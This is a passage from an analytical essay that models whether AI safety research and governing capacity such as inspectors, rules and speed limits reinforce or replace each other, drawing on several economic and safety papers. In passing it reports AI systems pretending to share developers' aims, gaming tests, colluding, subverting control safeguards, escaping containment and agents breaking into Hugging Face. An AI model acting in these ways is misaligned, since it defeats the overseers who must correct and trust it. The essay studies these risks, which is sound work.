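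R = R₀(1 − p)(1 − q) = R₀(1 − p − q + pq)

The last term makes the two layers substitutes. The cross-derivative of f with respect to p and q is −R₀, and the interaction is −R₀pq relative to a baseline with neither layer.

If safeguards and inspectors would each stop 60 of 100 incidents on their own, the inspectors see only the 40 that get past the safeguards, and they stop 24 of those. Together the two layers stop 84 incidents, which is 36 fewer than the 120 obtained by adding their separate effects. The effects do not interact when measured as ratios, because each layer stops 60% of the incidents that reach it whether or not the other is present. The same is true of any two barriers that fail independently.

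The negative interaction doesn't depend on the layers being statistically independent. If each layer stops the same incidents whether or not the other exists, the number they stop together is the sum of what each stops alone minus the overlap. The interaction therefore equals minus the overlap, and it reaches its maximum of zero only when the layers stop entirely different incidents. Two layers that each stop 60 of 100 incidents must overlap on at least 20.

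Writers on AI safety often call two methods complementary because they cover different dangers, which is a weaker claim than saying they interact positively. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, for example, calls its proposed audits complementary to control techniques (safeguards meant to hold even against a model that tries to subvert them) because the two reduce risk at different stages of research. Working at different stages may remove the overlap between them, which would bring the interaction up to zero. The interaction would be positive only if the audits made the control techniques work better, or the other way round.

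### Shared failures

The overlap grows when both layers tend to miss the same incidents. If each layer misses a share m, and their failures have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

If each layer misses 40% of incidents (m = 0.4), two independent layers both miss 16 of 100. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 28, so together they stop 72 instead of 84, and the interaction falls from −36 to −48. At a correlation of 1, they stop 60, the same number as one layer alone.

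Correlation between failures has a far larger effect when there are many layers. Dung and Mai consider ten safety techniques that each fail with a probability of 10%. The probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if they are perfectly correlated.

Dung and Mai judged seven ways of training or designing safe AI against seven conditions that could make them fail, to see how much the weaknesses of real techniques overlap. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is vulnerable to five of these conditions, including a model that pretends to share its developers' aims. Weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model, is vulnerable to the same five and to collusion between AI systems, so adding it to human feedback gives no protection against those five.

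Other pairs look better, such as debate and representation engineering. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. The only condition that clearly makes both fail is a model generalising from its training in dangerous ways. But nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice, or whether developers could combine it with current training methods.

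Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and parts of it are inconsistent. In their table, they list iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. Two techniques that share a weakness also don't necessarily have correlated failures, since both could be vulnerable to deception but fail on different models.

Dung and Mai's analysis also covers only safety measures. They leave out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance, but consider them promising additions because they differ so much from training techniques. Whether governing capacity fails for different reasons than safety measures do depends on what evidence inspectors use. If they rerun the developer's tests, a model that has learned to behave well in those tests will pass both times. Inspectors who read internal logs or talk to staff are less likely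 to repeat the developer's mistakes.

Tests can also become less reliable with repeated use. A post on the alignment blog of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposes surrounding a model with about half a dozen separate safeguards, in the expectation that no model of the relevant ability could subvert all of them at once. It warns that developers who keep retraining a model until it passes the same tests create selection pressure that undermines those tests.

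The value of checking also depends on who does it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes human checkers as fast becoming the weak point in oversight, because AI systems produce ever longer and more complex outputs. Using AI to check AI removes the shortage of checkers but may increase the correlation between the checker's errors and the system's. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) assume that an AI checker has the same blind spots as the system it checks if the two share an architecture. In their model, replacing human checkers with such systems makes alignment decay many times faster, even as the measured share of verified work rises. The direction of this effect is plausible, but they assume the size of the penalty for shared blind spots rather than estimating it.

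### Minimum levels

Some combinations of safety measures and governing capacity achieve nothing until both are good enough. Suppose a safeguard must reach a certain quality before it resists a determined attacker, and a regulator needs a certain number of staff before it can inspect anyone. The risk might then be 20% with neither or only one of these in place, and 12% with both. The entire 8-percentage-point reduction comes from the interaction.

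A smoother version is the weakest-link formula, f = min(s, g), where the smaller input sets the level of safety. Starting from s = 1 and g = 1, raising either input to 2 changes nothing, while raising both adds 1. But if s is 3 and g is 1, raising g to 2 adds 1 whether or not s also rises, so the interaction is zero. A weakest link produces strong complementarity only when the two inputs are roughly equal. Otherwise, a funder does better to pay only for the scarcer one.

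Carlsmith uses a threshold to think about AI safety more broadly. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, each developer has a capability frontier, meaning the most powerful systems it has built or deployed so far, and a safety range, meaning the most powerful systems it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Three abilities help:

- Safety progress extends the range.
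- Risk evaluation tracks and forecasts how dangerous further development would be.
- Capability restraint holds development back when continuing would be unsafe.

Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime give off poison gas when touched. Safety progress, which corresponds to safety measures, is a heat-lamp that melts the slime harmlessly. Risk evaluation is a flashlight, and capability restraint is the ability to stand still until the way is clear. Both are mostly a matter of governing capacity. The explorer needs the flashlight and the ability to stop together, because someone who can't stop will step in slime they can see, and someone without a flashlight can stay safe only by hardly moving.

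In the model, whether safety measures and governing capacity are complements depends on how much of the gap between capability and safety each can close. Suppose a developer is heading for capability level 10 and its safety range ends at 6, leaving a gap of 4. If a safety programme would extend the range by 2 and a governing body could hold the frontier back by 2, avoiding disaster requires both, so they are complements. If each could close the whole gap by itself, they are substitutes. If each could close only 1, even both together would fail, and the interaction is zero.

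Carlsmith calls this a highly simplified toy model. It puts capability on a single scale, treats safety as yes-or-no, and begins with one developer. It also separates abilities that overlap in practice, since researchers who learn how to make a system safe usually also learn something about how dangerous it is.

Time also links safety measures to governing capacity. Carlsmith argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that safety progress takes time and that restraint can supply it. If progress is the rate of research multiplied by the time available, the two factors are complements for the same reason as safeguards and their enforcement. Suppose research extends the safety range by 1 unit a month for four months, for a total of 4 units. Doubling the rate gives 8 units, adding two months gives 6, and doing both gives 12. The combined gain of 8 units exceeds the sum of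 the separate gains (4 and 2) by 2, so the interaction is +2.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, similarly argue that racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as able as the most competent people at every cognitive task, would make technical safety research less likely to succeed. But they also describe the opposing view that safety researchers need more capable models, both to study and to help with the research. If restraint delays those models, research may slow. For example, six months of research at two-thirds of the original rate would produce no more progress than four months at the full rate.

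### Verification as a bottleneck

Catalini and colleagues model an economy in which AI agents do a growing share of the work and people struggle to check it. Firms hand a task to an agent when that costs less than a person's wage. People can afford to verify the result when the cost of checking, c, is below a set budget. That cost is

c = w·t/S

where w is the checker's wage, t is the time before errors come to light, and S is the checker's stock of experience. A faulty line of code may fail within milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years to show.

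As computing power grows, agents become cheap enough for almost every task. The share of work that people can afford to check then limits the share that is both automated and verified. Automation can also lower this limit. In the model, people gain experience from routine work and simulated practice. If routine work halves and nothing replaces it, experience eventually halves too, and the cost of checking doubles at the same wage.

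More spending may not quickly increase the capacity for human oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports finding no literature on how to scale human oversight to large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments that automated research produces.

This bottleneck lies between doing work and checking it, which is not the same as a weakest link between safety measures and governing capacity. For harm, Catalini and colleagues use a different equation:

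X = (1 − τ)(1 − v)L

X is the amount of harmful, unverified work, τ is how aligned the agents are, v is the share of their work that is verified, and L is the total amount of their work. Either perfect alignment or complete verification brings X to zero. The formula is the same as the one for independent layers, so alignment and verification are substitutes.

Suppose agents do 1,000 units of work. Raising τ from 0.6 to 0.8 halves the remaining misalignment, and raising v from 0.5 to 0.75 halves the unverified share:

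| | Harm from 1,000 units of work | Work allowed if harm may not exceed 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither improvement | 200 | 500 |
| Better alignment | 100 | 1,000 |
| More verification | 100 | 1,000 |
| Both | 50 | 2,000 |

Each improvement alone prevents 100 units of harm and both together prevent 150, so the interaction is −50. The last column shows how much work agents may do under a fixed limit on harm, a policy that Catalini and colleagues also discuss. Calculated from the same equation, the interaction there is +500. A regulator who wants less harm from existing systems and a company that wants permission to expand could therefore both be right even if they disagree about whether alignment and verification are complements.

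The model becomes more complicated when alignment itself needs upkeep. It then settles at

τ = T/(T + ηΔ)

where T is human effort spent on steering and checking agents, Δ is the gap between the tasks agents can do and the tasks people can afford to verify, and η is the speed at which alignment decays because of that gap. Differentiating the formula shows that narrowing the gap makes extra effort more productive when alignment is below 50% and less productive when it is above.

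For example, when η = 1, T = 0.1 and Δ = 0.4, alignment is 20%. Doubling the effort (T) or halving the gap (Δ) raises it to 33%, and doing both raises it to 50%, an interaction of about +3 points. With η still at 1, but T = 0.4 and Δ = 0.2, alignment starts at 67%. Either change alone raises it to 80%, and both together raise it to 89%, an interaction of about −4 points.

T covers some checking as well as safety work, so it doesn't correspond exactly to safety measures. The equations are also based on assumptions rather than data. Still, the formula gives one reason governing capacity might help safety work most where systems are least reliable.

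### Governance, defence and deployment in one firm

Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that decides how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on protecting it from cyberattacks. The firm's profit is

π = (θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)]·λαθ − d

Here α is the extent of deployment, d is spending on defence, θ is the capability of the AI, and μ is how ready the firm is to use it. An attack succeeds with probability α/(α + d). A successful attack causes damage λαθ, where λ is lower in a firm with better governance. Choi uses "governance" to mean access controls, separation of data and limits on how far a breach can spread.

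Choi assumes that firms with immature governance give more capable systems wider access, so damage increases with capability. If λ is high enough, a more capable model can lead the firm to deploy less AI.

When λθ is above 1, the firm does best by spending √(λθ) − 1 on defence for each unit of AI it deploys. This leaves a breach probability of 1/√(λθ). The best level of deployment is then

α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

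Better governance lowers λ and so raises deployment. Choi concludes that governance and AI deployment are complements.

As an illustration, Choi sets θ and μ to 2 and scales λ to the average cost of a data breach in each industry, which gives 2 for healthcare and 1.25 for financial services. If better governance moved a firm from the first value to the second, the formulas imply these changes:

| | λ = 2 | λ = 1.25 |
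|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 1.00 | 1.84 |
| Defence spending per unit deployed | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Probability of a breach | 50% | 63% |
| Expected loss per unit deployed | 2.00 | 1.58 |
| Total expected loss | 2.00 | 2.91 |

The firm spends less on defending each unit because there is less damage to prevent. With deployment fixed at 1, better governance would cut the expected loss from 2 to 1.25 if defence spending stayed at 1. The firm instead lowers its defence spending to 0.58, so the loss falls only to 1.58. It gives up 0.33 of the possible 0.75 reduction in exchange for spending less on defence.

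Governance is a complement to deployment in the firm's profit but a substitute for defence in reducing its losses. The expected loss is a probability multiplied by an amount of damage, so when either one is lower, reducing the other avoids less loss. Deployment is not a safety measure, so the fact that it complements governance is not evidence that safety measures and governing capacity are complements.

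Under the definitions in earlier sections, limits on how far a breach can spread are a safety measure, while the monitoring that Choi counts as defence is closer to governing capacity. Swapping the labels doesn't change the sign of the interaction.

The choice of outcome matters in the table's last row, where each unit of AI has become safer but the firm deploys so much more of it that total expected losses rise by 45%. The firm accepts the higher losses because it also earns more, but customers and partners who bear part of the damage may end up worse off. Choi allows for such outside losses and finds that the socially best level of deployment is never higher than the firm's own choice, and often lower.

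Firms may also leave their governance weak even when improving it would benefit them. Choi adds a cost of kI²/2 for lowering λ by an amount I, so each further improvement costs more than the last. With k = 10, a firm that starts at λ = 2 stops at about 1.9. The model covers a single period and assumes that attackers don't adapt. There are no data yet on how much authority firms give to more capable AI.

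### Telling the mechanisms apart

Many inspectorates both enforce the use of safeguards and catch incidents themselves. Suppose inspectors raise the share of cases in which developers use a safeguard from a₀ to a₁, and also stop a share q of the incidents that remain. If research improves the safeguard by Δs, the risk falls by R₀·Δs·a₀ without the inspectors and by R₀·Δs·a₁(1 − q) with them. The interaction is the difference:

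I = R₀·Δs·[a₁(1 − q) − a₀]

Safeguards and inspectors are complements if a₁(1 − q) is greater than a₀. If inspectors raise the use of safeguards from 40% to 80%, as in the first example, the two are complements only if inspectors stop fewer than half of the remaining incidents. Inspectors who stop more than half are a substitute for better safeguards, even though they double the use of safeguards.

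All three shares are observable in principle. Deployment records can show how often developers switch a safeguard on, with and without inspection. Incidents involving systems that lack the safeguard can show how many the inspectors stop without its help. Other facts also separate the mechanisms:

| What to observe | Inspectors enforce use | Inspectors catch what safeguards miss | Both must reach a minimum |
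|---|---|---|---|
| Use of safeguards | Rises with inspection | Same with or without inspection | May rise without reducing incidents |
| Incidents that inspectors stop where there are no safeguards | None | Many | None |
| Proportional effect of better safeguards | Larger with inspection | The same, or smaller if failures are shared | None until inspection is adequate |
| Effect of a small increase in one input | Some | Some | Often none |

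A small pilot that finds no effect is weak evidence against a larger programme, because safety measures or governing capacity may have no effect below some minimum level. Researchers would need to try several levels of each.

Researchers could test for shared failures by planting 100 known faults in test systems and recording which ones the safeguards miss and which ones the inspectors miss. If each misses 40 and their misses are independent, both should miss about 16 of the same faults. If both miss 28, the correlation is 0.5, and the inspectors are catching fewer of the faults that get past the safeguards than their overall detection rate suggests.

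The same approach can measure the interaction directly, provided that neither layer ever causes an incident. Some planted faults would be stopped only by the two layers together, for example because inspectors notice that a filter is switched off and have it turned on. Others would be stopped by either layer alone. The interaction is the number of faults in the first group minus the number in the second, so 30 faults that need both layers and 10 that either could stop would give +20. Investigators of real accidents can't easily make this count, because incidents that a safeguard stops early leave few records.

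## Models of how developers and governments react

Developers may change their behavior when someone funds safety research or hires inspectors, a possibility the calculations so far left out. A company might do less safety work because another has already done it, or treat a new safeguard as a reason to release a more powerful model. A government might lose interest in AI once accidents stop. Such reactions can cancel a predicted joint effect, or create one between measures that would otherwise be largely unrelated.

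### Safety rules in a supply chain

Often one company trains a general-purpose AI model and a specialist company adapts it for a purpose such as medical screening. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, ask what happens when a regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies.

In their simplest model, the developer brings safety to a level β₀, and the specialist then raises it to β₁. The finished product earns r for each unit of safety. The developer gets a share δ of the revenue and the specialist gets the rest. Their profits are

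U_G = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

U_D = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

where G stands for the general developer, D for the domain specialist, and c₀ and c₁ for their costs. Costs rise with the square of each contribution, so every further step is more expensive than the last.

Suppose the companies split revenue equally, with r = 2 and c₀ = c₁ = 0.5. Each then earns 1 for every unit of safety in the finished product and pays half the square of its own contribution. With no rule, each contributes 1, because any further contribution would cost it more than it earns, and final safety is 2.

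Now the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 1.6, which is below the 2 it already reaches. This rule allows the developer to contribute nothing. The specialist then supplies all 1.6 units, because a profit of 0.32 is better than none. The developer's profit rises from 1.5 to 1.6. Without the rule, a developer who contributed nothing would have had a product at level 1 and a profit of 1.

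Requiring the developer to reach 1 as well removes this option:

| Rule | Developer contributes | Specialist contributes | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Specialist must reach 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.32 |
| Developer must reach 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Both rules | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The interaction between the rules is 2 − 1.6 − 2 + 2 = +0.4, so they are complements. But the outcome with both rules is no better than with neither. The positive interaction comes entirely from the developer's rule undoing the damage done by the specialist's.

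In this example, the specialist's rule backfires at any level between 1.5 and 2. Below 1.5, the developer earns more by continuing to contribute. Above 2, the rule requires more than the companies would have done without it. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this kind, the rule backfires at some level for any revenue split that gives both companies a share.

Stricter rules turn the interaction from positive to negative. If the specialist must reach 2.2 and the developer 1.1, the specialist's rule alone gives 2.2, the developer's alone gives 2.1, and both give 2.2, so the interaction is −0.1. There is still a case for having both rules. Under the specialist's rule alone, the developer contributes only about 0.1, just enough to keep the specialist from giving up, and takes almost all the profit. Under both rules, each company earns about 1.6, more than with no regulation, because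 the rules bind each company to do the extra work that the other would have liked it to commit to.

The model compares combinations of rules rather than budgets. It assumes strict penalties for anyone who breaks a rule, so it leaves out the regulator's staff and money. The results bear on whom inspectors should check but not on how many inspectors to hire.

### When the developer's fee depends on its safety work

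In Nikita Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, a developer's customers also do further safety work, but a minimum standard never reduces safety. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their use of quadratic costs and to their not modelling competition and bargaining directly. In Tsoy's model, several firms compete to sell products built on the same AI model, and accidents become rarer as companies train on more safety data.

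The timing of the bargain probably matters a lot too. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies agree on revenue shares before either does any work, so a developer who does nothing keeps its share. In Tsoy's model, the developer invests first and then negotiates an access fee with each firm. A firm will pay more for an AI model that needs less further training, so a developer who leaves the work to its customers loses fees. Real contracts could resemble either arrangement.

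Customers in Tsoy's model still cut their own effort when the developer does more. If a firm wants a total of k_m units of safety data and the developer's data are worth n^ρ units to it, the firm adds

k = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

The exponent ρ is below 1 because general data are less useful for a firm's particular tasks. Suppose the firm wants 100 units. If the developer's data are worth 30, the firm adds 70. If someone pays the developer to raise its contribution to 50, the firm adds only 50, and the total is still 100. This is crowding out, where one party reduces its effort because another has paid for similar effort. Tsoy emphasises that the total never falls, but whoever paid for the extra 20 units has saved the firm money without making its product safer. The total rises only when the developer's contribution exceeds 100, by which point the firm has stopped contributing.

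### Audits, fines and subsidies

Tsoy compares audits, fines and subsidies one at a time, but the formulas also show how they combine. A firm's target is

k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

where b reflects how much accidents cost the firm, λ is the price of safety data, A is how strongly the firm's profit depends on its costs, and β is how quickly accidents decline with more data. Fines raise b and subsidies lower λ. Suppose β = 1 and the developer contributes less than the firm's target. The target is then proportional to √(b/λ), and the probability of an accident is inversely proportional to the target. With invented starting values, the results are:

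| | Safety data | Probability of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 4% |
| Fines that quadruple b | 200 | 2% |
| A subsidy that cuts λ by three quarters | 200 | 2% |
| Both | 400 | 1% |

Fines depend on governing capacity and the subsidy pays for safety measures, so combining them comes close to combining the two kinds of spending. Fines and the subsidy are complements in producing safety data, with an interaction of +100, but substitutes in preventing accidents, because each alone reduces the risk by 2 percentage points and both together reduce it by only 3. A study that used companies' safety spending as its outcome would therefore get the sign of the interaction wrong for accidents.

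Under an audit that enforces a minimum, unlike under a fine, the total amount of safety is the larger of the minimum and the amount the firm would choose anyway. If the minimum is 150 and a subsidy would raise the firm's own choice from 100 to 120, the subsidy adds nothing to safety once the audit is in place. The subsidy could still be useful because it lowers the cost of complying, and some firms would otherwise stop using the model under a very strict rule.

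Tsoy assumes that a regulator can buy a working audit at a fixed administrative cost, so the model can't show what happens when an inspectorate has half the staff it needs. The model also leaves out catastrophic risk. Its accidents are more like a travel agency's chatbot giving customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Firms can learn what such errors cost them and decide how much to spend on preventing them, which is much harder with a disaster that has never happened.

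### Extra resources in a race

Developers who are competing to be first also have to divide their resources between safety and speed. An early model of this choice looked at the price of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, have each developer divide its compute between performance, p, and safety, s:

p = B·X_p^β

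s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ)

X_p and X_s are the amounts of compute the developer uses for performance and safety, and s is the odds that the developer avoids a disaster. A and B measure how productive the developer is, and α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute. The exponent θ represents the safety tax. When θ is high, more powerful systems are much harder to make safe.

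Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and cheaper compute lets a developer quadruple the compute it devotes to safety and to performance. Performance then doubles, and the odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 41% if θ is 0.5 but fall by 29% if θ is 1.5. Jensen and colleagues solved the model numerically for two identical competitors and found that more expensive compute makes the outcome safer if and only if θ is greater than α/β.

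Subsidising a single developer can also raise or lower safety, depending on the size of the subsidy. A small subsidy may intensify the race and reduce safety. A very large one leaves the other developers practically unable to compete, so the favoured developer no longer has to focus on performance and can spend heavily on safety.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that each divide a limited budget between speed, which improves a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe. Adding firms while keeping the industry's total resources fixed shifts those resources towards speed. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but it reduces the risk of catastrophe when the number of firms is below a critical level and increases the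 risk when the number is above it.

The sign changes at the point where firms' expected payoff from reaching AGI turns negative. Above that point, they race anyway. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they had taken part, so they may as well try to win.

A simplified race shows one way that the effect of extra resources on safety could depend on whether firms expect to gain or lose from AGI. Suppose that risk depends on the share of resources each firm devotes to safety, and that extra resources for everyone bring the end of the race closer. Firms that expect to gain from AGI then lose less by being careful, because they will soon have another chance to win something valuable. Firms that expect to lose from it have more reason to try to win now, because a rival's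 dangerous system will arrive sooner and that makes waiting worse.

This matters for safety grants because developers can easily move money between uses. If a developer receives a grant for safety research and shifts the same amount of its own money to speed, the grant works like any other resource, and its effect would depend on the number of competitors. Dziuda suggests limiting that number and then offering support, so that the remaining firms can work on safety as well as new capabilities.

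In such a market, financial support and a limit on the number of firms could be strong complements. Suppose, with invented figures, that support raises risk from 30% to 33% when there are many firms but lowers it from 20% to 15% when there are few. The interaction is +8 percentage points. Limiting the number of firms is a different policy from hiring inspectors, but the example shows how government control over a market could make a harmful subsidy useful.

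### Risk compensation

A developer can also respond to better safety techniques by building or releasing something more dangerous. This is an example of risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a safety improvement has made risk-taking less dangerous. Unlike crowding out, it can happen even if the developer doesn't cut its own safety work. The economist Sam Peltzman made the classic claim in 1975, when he argued that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously.

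Robert Trager and colleagues modelled this behaviour in AI with the safety-performance trade-off model, which the research group Modeling Cooperation turned into an interactive web tool. In the model, a developer can have a more capable system at any given time if it accepts a higher chance of disaster. A safety breakthrough makes every level of performance safer. A developer that keeps performance the same gets the full safety benefit, but one that wants to beat its rivals can use some or all of that benefit to increase performance.

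How much a developer responds to a safety breakthrough depends on how much room it has to increase performance. If it is already at the performance boundary, where further gains are too expensive, the breakthrough simply reduces risk. If concern about safety is holding it well below the boundary, it may offset a small breakthrough entirely by increasing performance, and only a large one is sure to help. So safety research may do the most good at companies that care least about safety, because they are already pushing performance as far as they can.

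In *notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the same logic appears with a single developer and no race. Let S be the amount of safety work that others have done, and let C be the capability of the system the developer releases, measured by its value to the developer. The probability of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S). The developer chooses C to maximise

e^(−C/S)·(C + k)

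where k is the value it places on a world without the system, compared with a catastrophe. The best choice is C = S − k, or zero if S is less than k. The probability of survival is then e^(−(1 − k/S)), which falls as S rises whenever k is positive and the developer is releasing anything. Safety work backfires because it induces a developer who had been holding back to release much more.

This extreme result assumes that capability has no upper limit. Suppose instead that k = 1 and the developer gains nothing from capability above 3. The middle column below gives the probability of survival when the developer chooses freely. The last column gives it when the government enforces a maximum capability of 1, since the post suggests combining safety work with a cap on C:

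| Safety work, S | No legal limit | Capability limited to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 47% | 78% |
| 8 | 69% | 88% |
| 16 | 83% | 94% |

With no limit on capability, doubling safety work from 2 to 4 lowers the chance of survival by 13 percentage points, because the developer triples the capability of its system. With the limit, the same increase in safety work raises the chance of survival by 17 points. The limit has no effect when safety work is at 2, because the developer would have chosen a capability of 1 anyway. The interaction between safety work and the limit is therefore about +31 points.

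When safety work doubles from 8 to 16, safety work and governing capacity become substitutes rather than complements. The developer already has the most capability it wants, so it can't compensate for the added safety by building more. The extra safety work raises survival by 14 points without the limit and by 6 with it, an interaction of about −8 points. Risk compensation makes governing capacity a complement to safety work only while developers have room to compensate and inspectors can stop them.

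Whether AI developers have that room is disputed. One reader of the post objected that nobody was showing meaningful restraint, so there was little for safety work to undo, and that much safety research also helps people agree on how dangerous a system is. The post's author accepted that restraint was limited but expected it to grow as systems became more dangerous. Even when developers do compensate for safety work, they take time to respond, and until then the work reduces risk in full.

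Modeling Cooperation describes it as highly unlikely that safety improvements would increase total risk in practice, because this result requires the improvement to apply at all levels of performance and a particular formula to determine who wins the race. Increased risk-taking that offsets only part of the safety gain requires much weaker assumptions.

Governments competing with each other may have more or less room for caution than companies, depending on their relationship. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states, a country that is behind waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if it has little capability.

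### Safety measures with a limit on speed

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies compensation in a race between three developers. Each developer chooses how much of its compute to devote to research that makes its models more capable. Faster research improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize but adds to a danger that all three share.

Gan models a 25% increase in the productivity of safety research. If developers kept working at the same speed, the probability of a catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But they increase the share of compute they devote to capability research from 50% to 61%, so the probability falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tested, the developers' response offset between 26% and 34% of the safety gain.

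The model also produces all four figures for an interaction. One policy makes every developer devote 25% of its compute to safety instead of 5%. The other is a common rule that sets the speed of capability research at the level that is best for the developers as a group:

| | Developers race | Common rule on speed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of compute on safety | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 25% of compute on safety | 53.6% | 4.1% |

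More safety work lowers the risk by 21.4 percentage points in the race and by 1.7 under the common rule, an interaction of about −20 points. Proportionally, safety work and the rule hardly interact, since safety work cuts the risk by about 29% in both cases. The result differs from the single-developer example because the limit here removes most of the danger on its own, leaving little for safety work to prevent. In the single-developer example, the limit changed nothing until safety work gave the developer a reason to exceed it.

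Gan took the 75% figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose other values to match an assumed race, so the table illustrates a mechanism and is not a forecast. The table also assumes that someone can enforce the common rule. If only one developer slows to the speed the rule would set, its rivals reduce their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This reduction is about a quarter of what the rule achieves when it binds everyone.

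Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies committed to internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee, but not to any limit on speed. Gan concludes that the accord could reduce risk by increasing safety work but would leave the incentive to race essentially unchanged. The model does not account for how well auditors do their job. An auditor who could halt a dangerous training run would limit speed as well as check safeguards, but the accord is voluntary and sets no penalties.

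### Outside safety work and warning signs

An argument made in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, extends these worries to charities and governments that pay for safety research. Its premise is that companies invest in safety until further spending is no longer profitable. If a charity funds a technique that a company would soon have developed anyway, the company can spend less and end up equally safe.

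The next step in the argument is that visible failures alarm companies, voters and governments, who respond with more safety spending and stricter laws. Research that prevents those failures also prevents the response. On this view, risk may eventually end up about where it would have been without the research. The research could even do harm if the lost response would have been an international treaty.

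It makes exceptions for work that companies have little commercial reason to fund and that doesn't hide warning signs, such as ambitious alignment research, methods for verifying treaties, and political advocacy. It also acknowledges that safety staff who care about catastrophic risk may do better work than people who only want to meet a company's targets. It treats controls on AI systems as very important once those systems could take over, since a failure then might leave nobody able to respond.

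The claim about company budgets depends on how closely outside research resembles the company's own. Suppose a company would do 100 units of safety work alone, a charity adds 30, and the company cuts its own work by a fraction φ of what the charity adds. The total is then 100 + 30(1 − φ). If φ is 1, as it is in Tsoy's model until the company's own effort reaches zero, the total stays at 100. If φ is 0.4, the total rises to 118.

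*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests where φ is likely to be low. Competition should lead AI companies to invest a good deal in preventing many kinds of accident, because safety is hard to separate from product quality. But the paper finds that they neglect forward-looking research on unlikely but extremely damaging catastrophes, so a charity that funds this research has less company effort to displace.

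Governing capacity could also prevent crowding out, depending on what inspectors enforce. If they require the company to maintain its own 100 units, the charity's 30 raise the total to 130. Without inspectors, and with φ equal to 1, the charity's money adds nothing, so the interaction is +30. If inspectors instead require a total of 120 from any source, the company cuts its work to 90 when the charity adds 30. The total is 120 with or without the charity, so the interaction is zero. The developer in Laufer and colleagues' model exploits the same weakness in a rule about the finished product.

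The claim about warning signs also requires that preventing an incident noticeably reduce the chance that a government acts, that the action reduce risk, and that this reduction outweigh the harm from letting the incident happen. Suppose only one incident would occur, it would have a 20% chance of triggering government action, and that action would lower the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points. Preventing the incident then gives up 1 percentage point of expected risk reduction.

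If ten such incidents are on the way, though, the chance that at least one triggers the action is 89%. Preventing one lowers that to 87%, which gives up only about 0.13 points. If incidents become more common as systems become more capable, as expected in the argument, each one is worth much less as a warning. A safety programme that prevented nearly all of them would give up much more of their value as warnings, but few outside funders could pay for that.

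Waiting for incidents also has drawbacks. Nobody can choose how large an incident will be, and an escape that was supposed to alarm a government might do serious damage before anyone contains it. In the example with one incident, a chance above 1% that it becomes the catastrophe itself would outweigh the benefit, even without counting ordinary losses to the victims. A law that arrives after the most dangerous systems are in use may also be too late.

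A warning also doesn't guarantee a useful response. The September argument itself says that pandemic preparedness might be better today if well-funded advocates had been ready before Covid-19, which implies that even a disaster on that scale wasn't enough to produce adequate preparedness. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* adds that evidence of misalignment will probably be confusing enough for developers to discredit some of the concerns it raises.

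Companies may also respond to alarm by adopting measures that only make them look safe. Redwood Research distinguishes better safety techniques, which provide more safety for a given sacrifice, from a larger safety budget, meaning a developer's greater willingness to make sacrifices. The two combine well when the people pushing for safety can choose which measures the developer adopts. When pressure comes from regulators or a public with different beliefs and priorities, the developer has reason to choose whatever satisfies them with the least sacrifice. A company's own safety spending could then replace a charity's useful research dollar for dollar and still leave the company less safe.

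Redwood Research favours techniques that still work when the company using them isn't especially sincere, such as control techniques, which outsiders can evaluate more reliably than alignment. Inspectors would add more to safety research that outsiders can evaluate than to research whose results only the developer can judge.

Governing capacity might also provide warnings without the damage. Testers who discover that a model can escape its containment, or inspectors who learn of a failed attempt, can alert a government before anyone outside the company is harmed. Safety research would then prevent harm while removing less of the evidence of danger, so it would be more valuable where such testers exist. This complementarity depends on governments responding to a test result or a near miss much as they would to a break-in.

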